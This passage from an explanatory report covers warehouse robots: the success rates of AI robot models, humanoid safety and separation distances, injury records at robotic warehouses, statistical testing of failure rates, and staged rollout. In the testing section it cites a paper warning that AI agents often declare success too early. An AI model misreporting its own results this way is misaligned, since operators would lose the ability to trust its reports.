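| Pigey | All twelve of the tasks given to π0.5 | 5 per task | 100% |

An average of 87.1 per cent is impressive for objects, rooms and camera positions that were new to the model, though scores varied widely between tasks. The robot put an apple on a plate in every trial, but scored 62 per cent when it had to put several objects in a bowl, as one would expect if errors accumulate over longer tasks. The score for the eight two-armed tasks was lower despite the extra training, probably because the tasks are harder, but it was still 15 points above the next-best model's. MolmoAct2 had scored 97.2 per cent on the simulated tasks mentioned earlier, so a buyer should give little weight to a simulation score in a sales presentation.

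Some of these averages also include marks for incomplete work. On the low-cost arm, a robot earned a quarter of a mark for reaching an object and half a mark for picking it up, even if it never put the object down in the right place, as a warehouse would need. In one simulated test, Fang and colleagues found that the object was in the correct place at some point in 15.8 per cent of attempts but still there at the end in only 7.8 per cent. Some placements were unstable, and sometimes the robot did not detect that it had finished and picked the object up again.

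π0.5's two rows show that a robot can have the motor skill for a job and still fail it. It moved an aubergine to a plate in four trials out of five when the instruction named the aubergine. When the instruction instead called for the ratatouille ingredient, it failed all five. It also failed every trial that involved finding the largest or smallest object. Warehouse software usually knows exactly which product it wants, so this weakness matters less there than in a kitchen, provided that the instruction names the product in terms the model has learned.

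Results for one model also vary between laboratories. π0.5 scored 95 per cent on plain pick-and-place in that test, but a version of it scored 45.2 per cent on the five tasks that Fang and colleagues gave to MolmoAct2 on the research arm. The objects and rooms differed, and Fang and colleagues deliberately randomised the camera positions. Both teams were also comparing π0.5 with a system of their own, so they had less reason to get the best possible results from it. Neither figure predicts how well the model would perform at a particular packing station.

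Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test it folded shirts on a large two-armed robot, although its training data included no laundry folding on that robot. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who were folding shirts by remote control on that robot for the first time. The researchers acknowledge that in such a large dataset it is hard to be sure which tasks are truly new.

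Whether a success rate is high enough depends on what happens after each failure. Suppose an arm attempts 300 picks an hour and an employee needs two minutes to sort out each failed one. At 90 per cent success, the 30 failures an hour would occupy one employee full-time. At 99 per cent, the three failures would take six minutes, so one employee could look after several robots. None of the average success rates for MolmoAct2 or π0.7 reaches 99 per cent. A robot that detects a missed grip can try again, which helps when the grip failed by chance, but much less when the robot misjudges an object, such as a shiny bag, every time.

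### Matching the robot to the task

Moving shelves, unloading trailers and picking mixed items make very different demands on a robot.

| Task | What varies | What a failure costs | Suitable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shelves in a closed area | Routes and traffic, but not the floor or the shelves | A blocked aisle, and a stop in that area while someone goes in | Wheeled robot with conventional navigation |
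| Unloading trailers | Carton size, condition and position, and how the load has shifted | Crushed goods, a collapsed stack and a lorry stuck at the dock | Purpose-built unloader with learned vision |
| Picking mixed items | Shape, weight, surface, packaging and how items overlap | A dropped or wrong item, cheap each time but frequent | Fixed arm with a learned policy, and people for the difficult items |

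Moving shelves hardly needs a vision-language-action model, because the operator controls the floor, the lighting and the shelf design, and engineers can remove most of the variation before the robot arrives. Learning is more useful for directing robot traffic, as with Amazon's DeepFleet. Systems that bring stock to people on similar principles already work at scale. In September 2026 GXO (2026), which runs warehouses for other firms, announced a system at Venlo in the Netherlands for the fashion brand Guess. It has 127 Exotec robots and handles between 40,000 and 70,000 pieces a day. The robots serve eight picking stations, so the awkward part of the job, taking one garment out of many, happens at a fixed and well-lit place.

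Unloading a trailer is harder because somebody else packed it and the load has shifted on the road. But the robot only has to grip a carton, pull it out and put it on a conveyor. It never has to fold, insert or open anything. This favours a strong arm on a heavy base, with a model that chooses which carton to take next. The choice matters most near the bottom of a stack, where pulling the wrong carton can bring down the rest. A person then has to climb in among loose cartons to clear them, which may be more dangerous than unloading by hand. GXO (2026) said in April that two sites in southern France serving the appliance retailer Electro Dépôt would receive robotic unloading systems, partly to reduce physical strain on employees. It gave no unloading speed or failure rate. A buyer would need both, measured on trailers packed as badly as the ones it receives.

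Learned policies are most useful for picking mixed items, because nobody can write rules for every soft bag and clear bottle in a catalogue of thousands. Distribution shift also does the most harm in this task, because the catalogue keeps changing. A firm can limit the harm by keeping the cameras and lights in fixed positions and starting with products the robot has handled well in trials. People can pick the other products until the robot has handled those well in trials too. The firm should treat a product in new packaging as a new product, even if the contents and barcode are the same.

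Robots can also make picking errors by repeating habits from their training data. Ai and colleagues note that if a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore the instruction and repeat the habit. They tested this by asking robots to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. π0.7 followed this reversed instruction much better than the company's earlier models did. If nine in ten parcels at a sorting station go left, a buyer should specifically check that the robot sends the others right.

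### Humanoids and the GXO plan

GXO has also signed an agreement with the robot maker Apptronik that could bring up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The companies have worked together since 2024, when GXO (2024) described the project as an early-stage proof of concept.

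The number depends on trials that have not begun. From 2027, the companies will test Apollo in working warehouses on picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes. They will assess each use separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If Apollo meets the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, and the companies "intend to progress" towards the full number. The plan is evidence that a large operator considers the technology worth testing, but its conditions suggest that GXO does not yet regard the case as proven.

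The tasks on that list differ widely in difficulty. Moving totes is closer to moving shelves, because a tote has a standard shape and the warehouse decides where it stands. Picking is harder because the robot has to handle the full variety of items in the catalogue, and a humanoid's legs don't help it grip a slippery bag. Legs may be worth paying for where a building has steps or workstations designed for people, but they bring a risk of falling that a wheeled base largely avoids. On a flat floor with a fixed route, the buyer should ask why a wheeled robot with an arm would not be enough.

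Tote moving is also the task a humanoid robot has done longest at GXO. Agility Robotics' Digit puts totes onto conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, under a contract signed in June 2024. Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, and that GXO will use it at two more US sites from early 2027. If the count started with the contract, that is roughly 120 totes a day. Outsiders can't tell whether this is a few busy hours or a slow day's work without knowing the number of robots and their working hours.

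Báo Mới points out that the companies supplied the tote count themselves and have not disclosed the operating cost or how long the robots take to pay for themselves. A total of completed totes also leaves out failed attempts. For a firm considering the same purchase, the most useful additional figure would be how many times per thousand totes a person had to correct, restart or take over from the robot, along with how many minutes each intervention took.

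## Running robots alongside workers

The Digit robots that moved those totes in Georgia worked apart from the staff. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's earlier models had to stay behind physical barriers, which limits the jobs they can take over. Without the barriers, robots could use the same aisles as people, but something else would have to prevent injuries.

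### Fences, stops and limits on force

A fence protects people even when a robot's sensors and software fail. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends separating pedestrians and vehicles wherever reasonably practicable, according to MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist*. But someone eventually has to go inside the fence. Fortune (2019) described a worker who entered Amazon's fenced robot area to pick up fallen items and clear traffic jams. Her safety there depended on a belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change route. She said it was nerve-racking at first to hear robots she couldn't see.

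Much of the guidance for robots that share a space with people comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists its four techniques. With a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its area and can resume when they leave. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while it maintains a minimum distance from people. Power and force limiting allows some contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press. With hand-guiding, a worker moves the robot directly, often to teach it a new movement.

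ISO/TS 15066, in the copy hosted by Certifico, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the person can recoil, as when a robot arm bumps a worker's shoulder in open space. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of the body against something else, such as a hand against a shelf. According to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*, the specification includes data for setting limits that avoid pain or discomfort. The installer still has to check the finished robot with its gripper and load, because a hard edge concentrates the same force on a smaller patch of skin.

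Force limits work best for light, slow machines. A 10-kilogram mass moving at half a metre per second has just over 1 joule of kinetic energy, while a 300-kilogram cart moving at 1 metre per second has 150 joules. Software cannot make a collision with that cart gentle, so the robot pulling it has to stop before it reaches anyone.

### How far away a robot must stay

ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared space. The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. In simplified form:

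distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + margin

Reaction time is the time between a person entering the sensor's range and the robot starting to brake. The margin covers errors in the measured positions and the distance a hand could reach past the sensor's boundary before being detected. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross give guidance on choosing the input values.

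Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, and the margin is 0.3 metres. The first row of the table gives the result. In the second row, the reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds, and in the third, the robot's speed is also halved, with the same braking strength.

| Case | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Margin | Distance needed |
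|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast perception | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Slow perception | 1.44 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 2.44 m |
| Slow perception, half speed | 1.12 m | 0.25 m | 0.05 m | 0.30 m | 1.72 m |

The extra 0.4 seconds of perception time adds more than a metre to the distance the robot must keep from people. If the robot were a single point, the circle people must stay out of would grow from about 6 to about 19 square metres. In an aisle that leaves 2 metres between the robot and a passer-by, the robot with fast perception could continue at full speed, but the one with slow perception would have to slow to about 0.7 metres per second. Driving slowly doesn't fully compensate for slow perception, because the person keeps walking while the software processes the image.

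The formula also depends on when the sensor first detects someone. A person who steps out from behind a rack one metre away is already too close to the robot in the first row, which would have to approach that corner at about 0.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 2.1 metres instead of 1.4, so the site may need a rule against running. If the software fails to recognise a person, the distance in its settings won't protect them.

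These calculations will matter more as robots move through more of the building. Amazon's first Proteus worked in dock areas, but the next version should be able to carry goods anywhere in a fulfilment centre, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Because Proteus moves heavy carts, the operator should measure its stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery floor it will cross.

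A buyer should also check which document a supplier followed. The second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications and cells, came out in February 2025. InMotion's vendor guide, *Cobot Safety*, says it includes the four techniques from ISO/TS 15066. The American National Standards Institute still sells ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification, with the 2025 standards in a package titled *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*. A certificate that mentions only "ISO 10218" could refer to the older edition, so the purchase contract should give the part number and year.

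### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm safe, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power, it "can fall over and crush you", according to Michele Silva of the functional safety firm Reynolds & Moore, quoted in Mint.

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a complete fall would release about 1,100 joules. Walking at 1 metre per second, it has only about 65 joules of kinetic energy, so a low speed limit does little to reduce the harm from a fall. A falling robot could also hit someone outside its path, more than 1.5 metres away.

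heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop on an earlier version of Digit that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling (a category 1 stop). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the power goes off once the robot has slowed down, and that Digit's safety controller supports functions at performance level d. But the stop relies on the robot's balancing response, for which Ding and colleagues could find no failure rate in their Unitree tests.

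A balanced stop may also take longer. If the robot in the first row of the table needed 1.5 seconds and half a metre to come to rest, the separation distance would rise from 1.4 metres to about 3.5 metres. The stop also cannot work if the battery or a leg motor has failed, because the robot needs both to stay upright.

The German company Neura Robotics has tried to make its humanoid robot's falls less dangerous. Its founder, David Reger, said that if a knee joint stops responding, the 80-kilogram 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, Mint reported. This could keep the robot from toppling onto someone a metre away, though it would still be dangerous to anyone kneeling beside it. This description comes from the company, so a buyer should ask for test results that include a complete loss of power, because motors without power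 cannot steer a collapse.

Some manufacturers use wheels instead of legs so that their robots don't fall over when they lose power. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". That is a strong claim for a machine that lifts goods from high racks, but the base does stay upright when the power goes off.

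### Digit 5 and the unfinished standard

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and said it had designed the robot to work near people without barriers. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, described how the robot responds to people. If it detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes very close, it can squat into a sitting position, which lowers its centre of mass and should make any fall less violent. Lights and sounds also warn people when the robot is about to move.

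Digit 5 uses AI and vision-based sensors to detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers the response when someone comes too close, according to techAU. This resembles the two-layer Simplex design. But the safety controller can respond only to people the sensors detect, and Velagapudi did not say exactly which sensors the robot carries. A buyer should ask whether the safety controller has its own sensor or relies entirely on the AI to detect people.

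Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and that it works in nine customer facilities. The earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so their hours are evidence of how well they handle totes but provide little evidence of how they behave when someone walks up to them. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Digit passed an independent laboratory's safety inspection at a customer's site in November 2025. That inspection, too, was of the older robot inside its closed area.

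Digit 5 had no comparable independent approval when Agility announced it. Velagapudi said the company was still building the safety file. Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union, but manufacturers can apply that mark to many machines without an outside inspection. A buyer should ask who examined the robot, and whether they tested it among people or behind a barrier.

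The international standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, is also unfinished. It was still under committee review in September 2026, and ISO's member countries must vote on it after that. ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028, according to Mint. Agility proposed a standard for this type of robot and is helping to write it. The company plans to give some customers Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. If both timetables hold, the first customers will have to judge the robot's safety without a finished standard.

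### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones in a study first published in *ILR Review* in April 2025. They drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK. Robotic centres had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and others that made people miss work. But they had 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties.

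The percentages alone don't show whether injuries rose overall. If a conventional warehouse had 40 severe and 40 non-severe injuries in a year, a robotic one with the same percentage differences would have 24 severe and about 71 non-severe, for a total of 95 instead of 80. If the conventional warehouse instead had 60 severe and 20 non-severe injuries, the total would fall from 80 to about 71.

Most of Amazon's robots in those years were the shelf carriers that work in closed areas, so the records can't show how safe newer machines such as Proteus are. The records do suggest that keeping people and robots apart is not enough to prevent strain injuries. Comparing robotic sites with conventional ones doesn't prove that a robot caused any particular injury, and the sites may also differ in size, age or the goods they handle.

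A faster pace of work is the most plausible explanation for the extra strains. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), published by Greenwood's own university, George Mason, reports that they rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Staff at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two or three times as high as at conventional sites. Nobody has independently verified those posts. If they are accurate, someone who used to reach for 1,000 items in a shift might now reach for 2,000 or 3,000 while walking much less.

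*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres of one US retailer. Some sites used robots, which determined the route, set the pace and did the hauling, while others used conveyors or hand-pulled carts for the same work. Workers at the robot sites gave similar answers to those at the conveyor sites, but reported less job satisfaction and less authority over decisions than those at the cart sites. The survey covered workers' experience of their jobs, not their injuries, but it suggests that a free-moving robot can control a worker's pace much as a conveyor does.

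The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's automated sites and said that the company's use of automation to maximise speed may be contributing (*Primed for Pain*). In 2019 the robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54 per cent more than the other sites, according to the coalition's figures in OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*.

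Different definitions may explain much of the apparent conflict between that figure and the finding of 40 per cent fewer severe injuries. A letter from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, counted an injury as serious if the worker lost time or moved to lighter duties. Burtch and colleagues classed injuries that led only to lighter duties as non-severe. If the coalition used "serious" as the letter did, its figure includes many strains of the kind that increased in their study.

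Amazon rejects the suggestion that more robots necessarily make work less safe. A spokesperson said that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and that the rate of injuries that caused someone to miss work fell by 70 per cent. The coalition's analysis of 2024 data found that serious injury rates at Amazon's US warehouses were nearly double those at other companies' warehouses. Amazon's rate could have fallen a great deal and still be higher than its competitors'. Neither set of figures separates robotic sites from conventional ones.

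Amazon also reports that recordable injuries at its US warehouses fell by 39 per cent over six years and lost-time injuries by 79 per cent. By these figures, the share of recorded injuries that led to time off work fell by about two-thirds. Injuries may have become less severe, or managers may have moved more injured people to light duties instead of sending them home. A buyer who sees only a supplier's lost-time rate can't tell which of these happened.

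### What a site manager should record

A site with no collisions may still have dangerous aisles and sore workers. The manager should record near misses, strain injuries and pick targets as well as collisions, by date and workstation, so that changes in one can be compared with changes in the others. The records should start several months before the robots arrive to provide a baseline.

A near miss could be defined as any time a person was inside the separation distance while the robot was still moving. The robot's log can supply the time, place, speed and load. Staff also need a quick way to report near misses, because the log will not include anyone the robot failed to detect. The manager should also count stops and alarms that occurred when nobody was nearby. Jim Ryan, who sells collision-warning equipment, told MHW Magazine that people come to ignore a buzzer that sounds at every corner,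 as they do a car alarm.

Strain records should include early reports of pain and any move to lighter duties, not just days off work. They should also cover agency workers, who may do much of the picking at busy times. Managers can compare a quiet month with December by dividing injuries by hours worked. US regulators express the rate per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees, so six strains in 100,000 hours would give a rate of 12.

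The manager should record each workstation's pick target, the rate people achieved, and how long each person stayed at the same task. Suppose the target rises from 200 to 300 items an hour in November and reports of shoulder pain double, while collisions stay at zero. The manager could return half the stations to the old target, rotate people between the faster and slower stations so that nobody keeps the faster pace all day, and check whether the reports fall before the next busy period.

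## Testing whether failures are rare enough

A picking arm that completes 200 test picks in a row could still fail four times an hour when working at 300 picks an hour. That rate would be a nuisance if the arm were dropping socks, but the site should close if the failures were near misses with an employee.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The buyer should count at least four kinds of event separately and write down their definitions before the trials begin, because it is tempting to excuse awkward cases afterwards. The table gives possible definitions for a picking arm and invented results for two arms that each attempt 1,000 picks.

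| Failure | Definition | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task not completed | The right item is not in the tote within 30 seconds | 10 | 10 |
| Goods damaged | A packer would refuse to ship the item | 0 | 6 |
| Intervention needed | A person has to correct, restart or take over from the arm | 1 | 10 |
| Person endangered | Someone is inside the separation distance while the arm is moving | 0 | 1 |

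Both arms have a success rate of 99 per cent. Arm A leaves ten items behind and usually collects them on a later pass. Arm B breaks things, needs help ten times and once moves while a person is within reach. That movement could happen during a successful pick, so the success rate might not reflect it.

A success rate can also hide how slow a robot is if the time limit is generous. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. It separated attempts that ran out of time from those that ended in an unrecoverable failure, such as an item lost outside the workspace or a safety stop. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same robot.

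Human effort can also vary much more than output. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared two sets of rules for a robot practising a task without routine resets. The robot needed 50 seconds per success under the first set and 57 under the second, but the human time per success was 2.3 seconds under the first and 10.4 under the second. The test was short, with only 11 interventions, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

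Testers also have to check that recorded successes really happened. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that AI agents often declare success too early, and recommends reporting how often they do. Test software can also record false successes. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. The researchers removed those scenes and watched the recording of every claimed success. A warehouse could check more cheaply by weighing the tote.

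### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails on each trial with probability p, and each trial is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, n has to be large enough that a robot failing at rate p would pass every trial no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

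The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. The number of failure-free trials needed is therefore about 3/p. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 failure-free trials, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Most published robot tests are far smaller. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), 20 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.9 per cent, or about one in seven. After 50 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 5.8 per cent.

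A supplier can shorten the test by accepting less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, whereas 95 per cent confidence would take 59. A buyer comparing two suppliers should check that both used the same confidence level.

A robot can still pass the test after a failure, but it needs more trials. With one failure, the number required rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, and with two it rises to about 6.3/p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, those are roughly 47,000 and 63,000 trials. The team should decide in advance how many failures it will allow, because if it restarts the count after every failure until it gets a clean run, even a poor robot will pass eventually.

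At 300 picks an hour, 30,000 picks take 100 hours, so a firm can test directly for dropped items. Failures that could injure someone must be much rarer, because one in 10,000 picks would mean one every 33 hours. Showing by trial alone that a machine meets even the loosest performance level would take 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or more than three years of continuous running, so engineers rely on evidence about the design instead. Developers of driverless vehicles have the same problem with test miles.

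### Long tasks and large fleets

Packing an order might take ten steps, from finding the item to closing the box. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed 90.4 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), so nearly one order in ten goes wrong. For 99 per cent of orders to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, because errors carry over from one to the next. If the team tested placing bottles in the box with only well-gripped bottles, its 99 per cent figure will be too high for the real task. Agia addresses this in planning by choosing the actions with the highest estimated chance of completing the whole sequence. A buyer can address it by testing complete orders.

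Small failure rates also add up across a fleet. Boston Dynamics makes Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. In December 2026 the company said that Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). If one box in a thousand caused a problem, there would be 800 problems a week. At five minutes each, they would take about 67 hours of staff time.

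The 99.9 per cent figure is an assumption for the arithmetic, not a measurement of Stretch. Kacper Nowicki, who runs the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, called that standard "the cost of being allowed in the building" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Nomagic concedes that its own vision-language-action models do not reach 99.9 per cent alone, and says it relies on older, conventional software to catch their errors.

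Like Digit's tote count, the total of 50 million boxes does not show how often people had to intervene or whether anyone was hurt. If Boston Dynamics could show that none of those boxes had led to an injury, the 3/p rule would put the injury rate below about one in 17 million boxes, but only if the boxes were independent trials of the same software.

Even then, the record would apply only within the robot's operating conditions, meaning the stated places, tasks and loads for which it is approved. Boston Dynamics (2026) specifies rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps and sides between 15 and 91 centimetres, in certain kinds of trailer and container. A site that receives sacks or shrink-wrapped trays couldn't rely on that record.

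### Failures that robots share

The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, but picks by robots that share a model are not independent. If the model misjudges a new glossy carton, every robot that handles one may drop it, and no number of successful picks of matt cartons, across any number of robots, would reveal the problem beforehand.

Statisticians have a rough correction for results that come in groups. If each group contains m trials, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n trials are worth about

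n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 30 robots make 1,000 picks each and ρ is only 0.01. The 30,000 picks are then worth about 2,700, and a clean record shows a failure rate below about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate ρ well from a test without failures, so a careful team would try several values.

Results cluster in real fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) recorded 9,834 attempts by a fleet of 96 robots. Two consecutively numbered robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while another two failed in most of theirs. There were also 30 fault incidents, which affected 22 of the robots. *Physical AI* adds that trials may be related because they share an operator or belong to the same long continuous run. Arkhangelskiy allows for related trials by grouping all the picks from one starting arrangement of the bin.

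Different models can also share a weakness. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies in simulation. When the researchers reworded familiar instructions, the policies completed between 48 and 92 per cent of the tasks. They then combined known actions and objects into 24 new instructions that a robot could feasibly carry out, and none of the policies completed any of them. Another thousand trials of the familiar tasks would not have exposed this weakness, and neither would buying a second model as a backup.

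Failures with a shared cause also happen at the same time. If 800 failed cases were spread evenly over a week, there would be about five an hour across all sites, which existing staff could probably handle. If a faulty update caused all 800 in one morning, every site would need help at once.

### Simulation, test sites and shadow operation

Simulation is the only sensible place to try the most dangerous cases, such as a person falling in front of a moving robot. Each case can also be repeated thousands of times with small changes, but those repetitions only measure performance in the simulator. *X2Real* (2026) lists sensor noise, the physics of contact, control delays and the quirks of particular hardware as things that real trials automatically include. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites one simulator whose success rates closely tracked those of real robots, but also notes that policies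 trained in simulation can fail badly on real ones. There is reason to begin physical trials once a system passes in simulation, and good reason to delay them if it fails.

At a test site, a team can choose the conditions and test under real physics, but there are usually too many combinations of conditions to try them all. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) varied factors such as the camera position, the wording of instructions and the starting position of objects, and used earlier results to select the most informative combination to test next. This method identifies strengths and weaknesses in fewer trials than random selection. However, a team that deliberately picks hard cases can't treat the failure rate in its tests as the site's everyday failure rate, because hard cases will be over-represented.

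Test runs should also be long. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a continuous test, usually lasting an hour, in which people reset the scene only when the robot cannot go on. Every reset after a timeout and every stop by an operator counts as an intervention. An arm that leaves each item slightly out of place might pass 50 separate trials but jam after 20 minutes of continuous operation.

In shadow operation, the model receives live data from the customer's site and records what it would do, while people or the existing system do the work. This tests how well the model handles the site's real mix of goods and whether it responds quickly enough on a busy day. It can't show whether a proposed grip would have held. It also hides compounding errors, because the model's mistakes never affect the next image it sees. Shadow operation suits purchasing better, because the firm can compare each proposed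 order with later sales. A purchasing agent may propose different orders from identical data, so the firm should run each day's data through it several times.

### A real-robot evaluation at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, shows how far a general-purpose model may be from the reliability a warehouse needs. It reports 5,699 paired comparisons, run between 17 September and 28 October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The comparisons used four kinds of robot and eight AI systems, of which five were vision-language-action models and three were general AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, connected to a robot.

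An evaluator at each site invented a task using the objects available. Two systems then attempted it one after the other, with the same robot and starting arrangement, and the evaluator did not know which system was which. No system had been trained on the specific task. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, and no system completed more than 13 per cent of its tasks in any category. The success rate fell from 30.7 per cent on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4 per cent on those rated 9 or 10.

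These figures partly reflect how ambitious the evaluators' tests were, and a warehouse would choose a narrower job. In a separate part of the study, the five vision-language-action models each learned 20 fixed tasks from 100 demonstrations per task, then attempted each task 25 times. π0.5 completed 93.6 per cent of its trials on the two-armed robots, but no model completed any of the five humanoid tasks, which included carrying a box.

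The 3/p rule applies even to a perfect score. π0.5 cleaned a table successfully in all 25 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. A score of zero can also include trials that were never run. Evaluators halted one model after a single attempt at a drawer task because it was unsafe, and scored the remaining 24 trials as failures. Its average score is therefore the same as that of a model that harmlessly missed the handle 25 times.

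### Releasing a robot in stages

A staged release limits how many robots can make a mistake before anyone has seen it. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used a short version in *RoboArena*, their robot-testing network across seven universities. They first checked that each new policy handled data in the right format. A trained evaluator, ready to step in, then ran the policy in a few scenes before it went to the rest of the network.

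A warehouse needs more stages. The illustrative numbers below are for a picking arm with a target of fewer than one intervention per 100 picks.

| Stage | What the robot does | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing physical | It passes every case on the hazard list | It fails any of them |
| Test site | Picks the buyer's own goods behind a barrier | It damages nothing in 3,000 picks and every emergency stop works | A stop fails or the arm leaves its permitted area |
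| Shadow operation | Nothing, while the model records its choices | Two weeks of records, including a busy day, contain no unexplained dangerous choice | The model repeatedly proposes movements outside the external limits |
| One robot | Picks a short list of products, with an attendant | It needs no more than 80 interventions in 10,000 picks | It endangers anyone, or needs 18 interventions in a batch of 1,000 |
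| A tenth of the fleet | Works at several sites with normal staffing | Four weeks pass within the same limits | The same serious failure appears at two sites |
| Whole fleet | Works normally | The limits continue to hold | Any earlier stopping condition occurs |

The limit is 80 interventions instead of 100 because a robot that just missed the target could easily record 95 by luck, but would record 80 or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time. The limit of 18 allows for bad luck. A robot that needs help once in 100 picks would average ten interventions per 1,000, and would reach 18 by chance in less than 2 per cent of batches. Both limits are less exact if failures cluster.

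*ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposed release test for robot policies, requires a policy to meet five thresholds at once, including at least 92 per cent successful grasps, at most 3 per cent drops and no collisions. This prevents a fast robot from making up for collisions with its speed. But "no collisions" means little without the number of trials, and at 300 picks an hour, a 92 per cent success rate would leave 24 failed grasps an hour. A buyer should likewise require a robot to meet every threshold, but set stricter ones.

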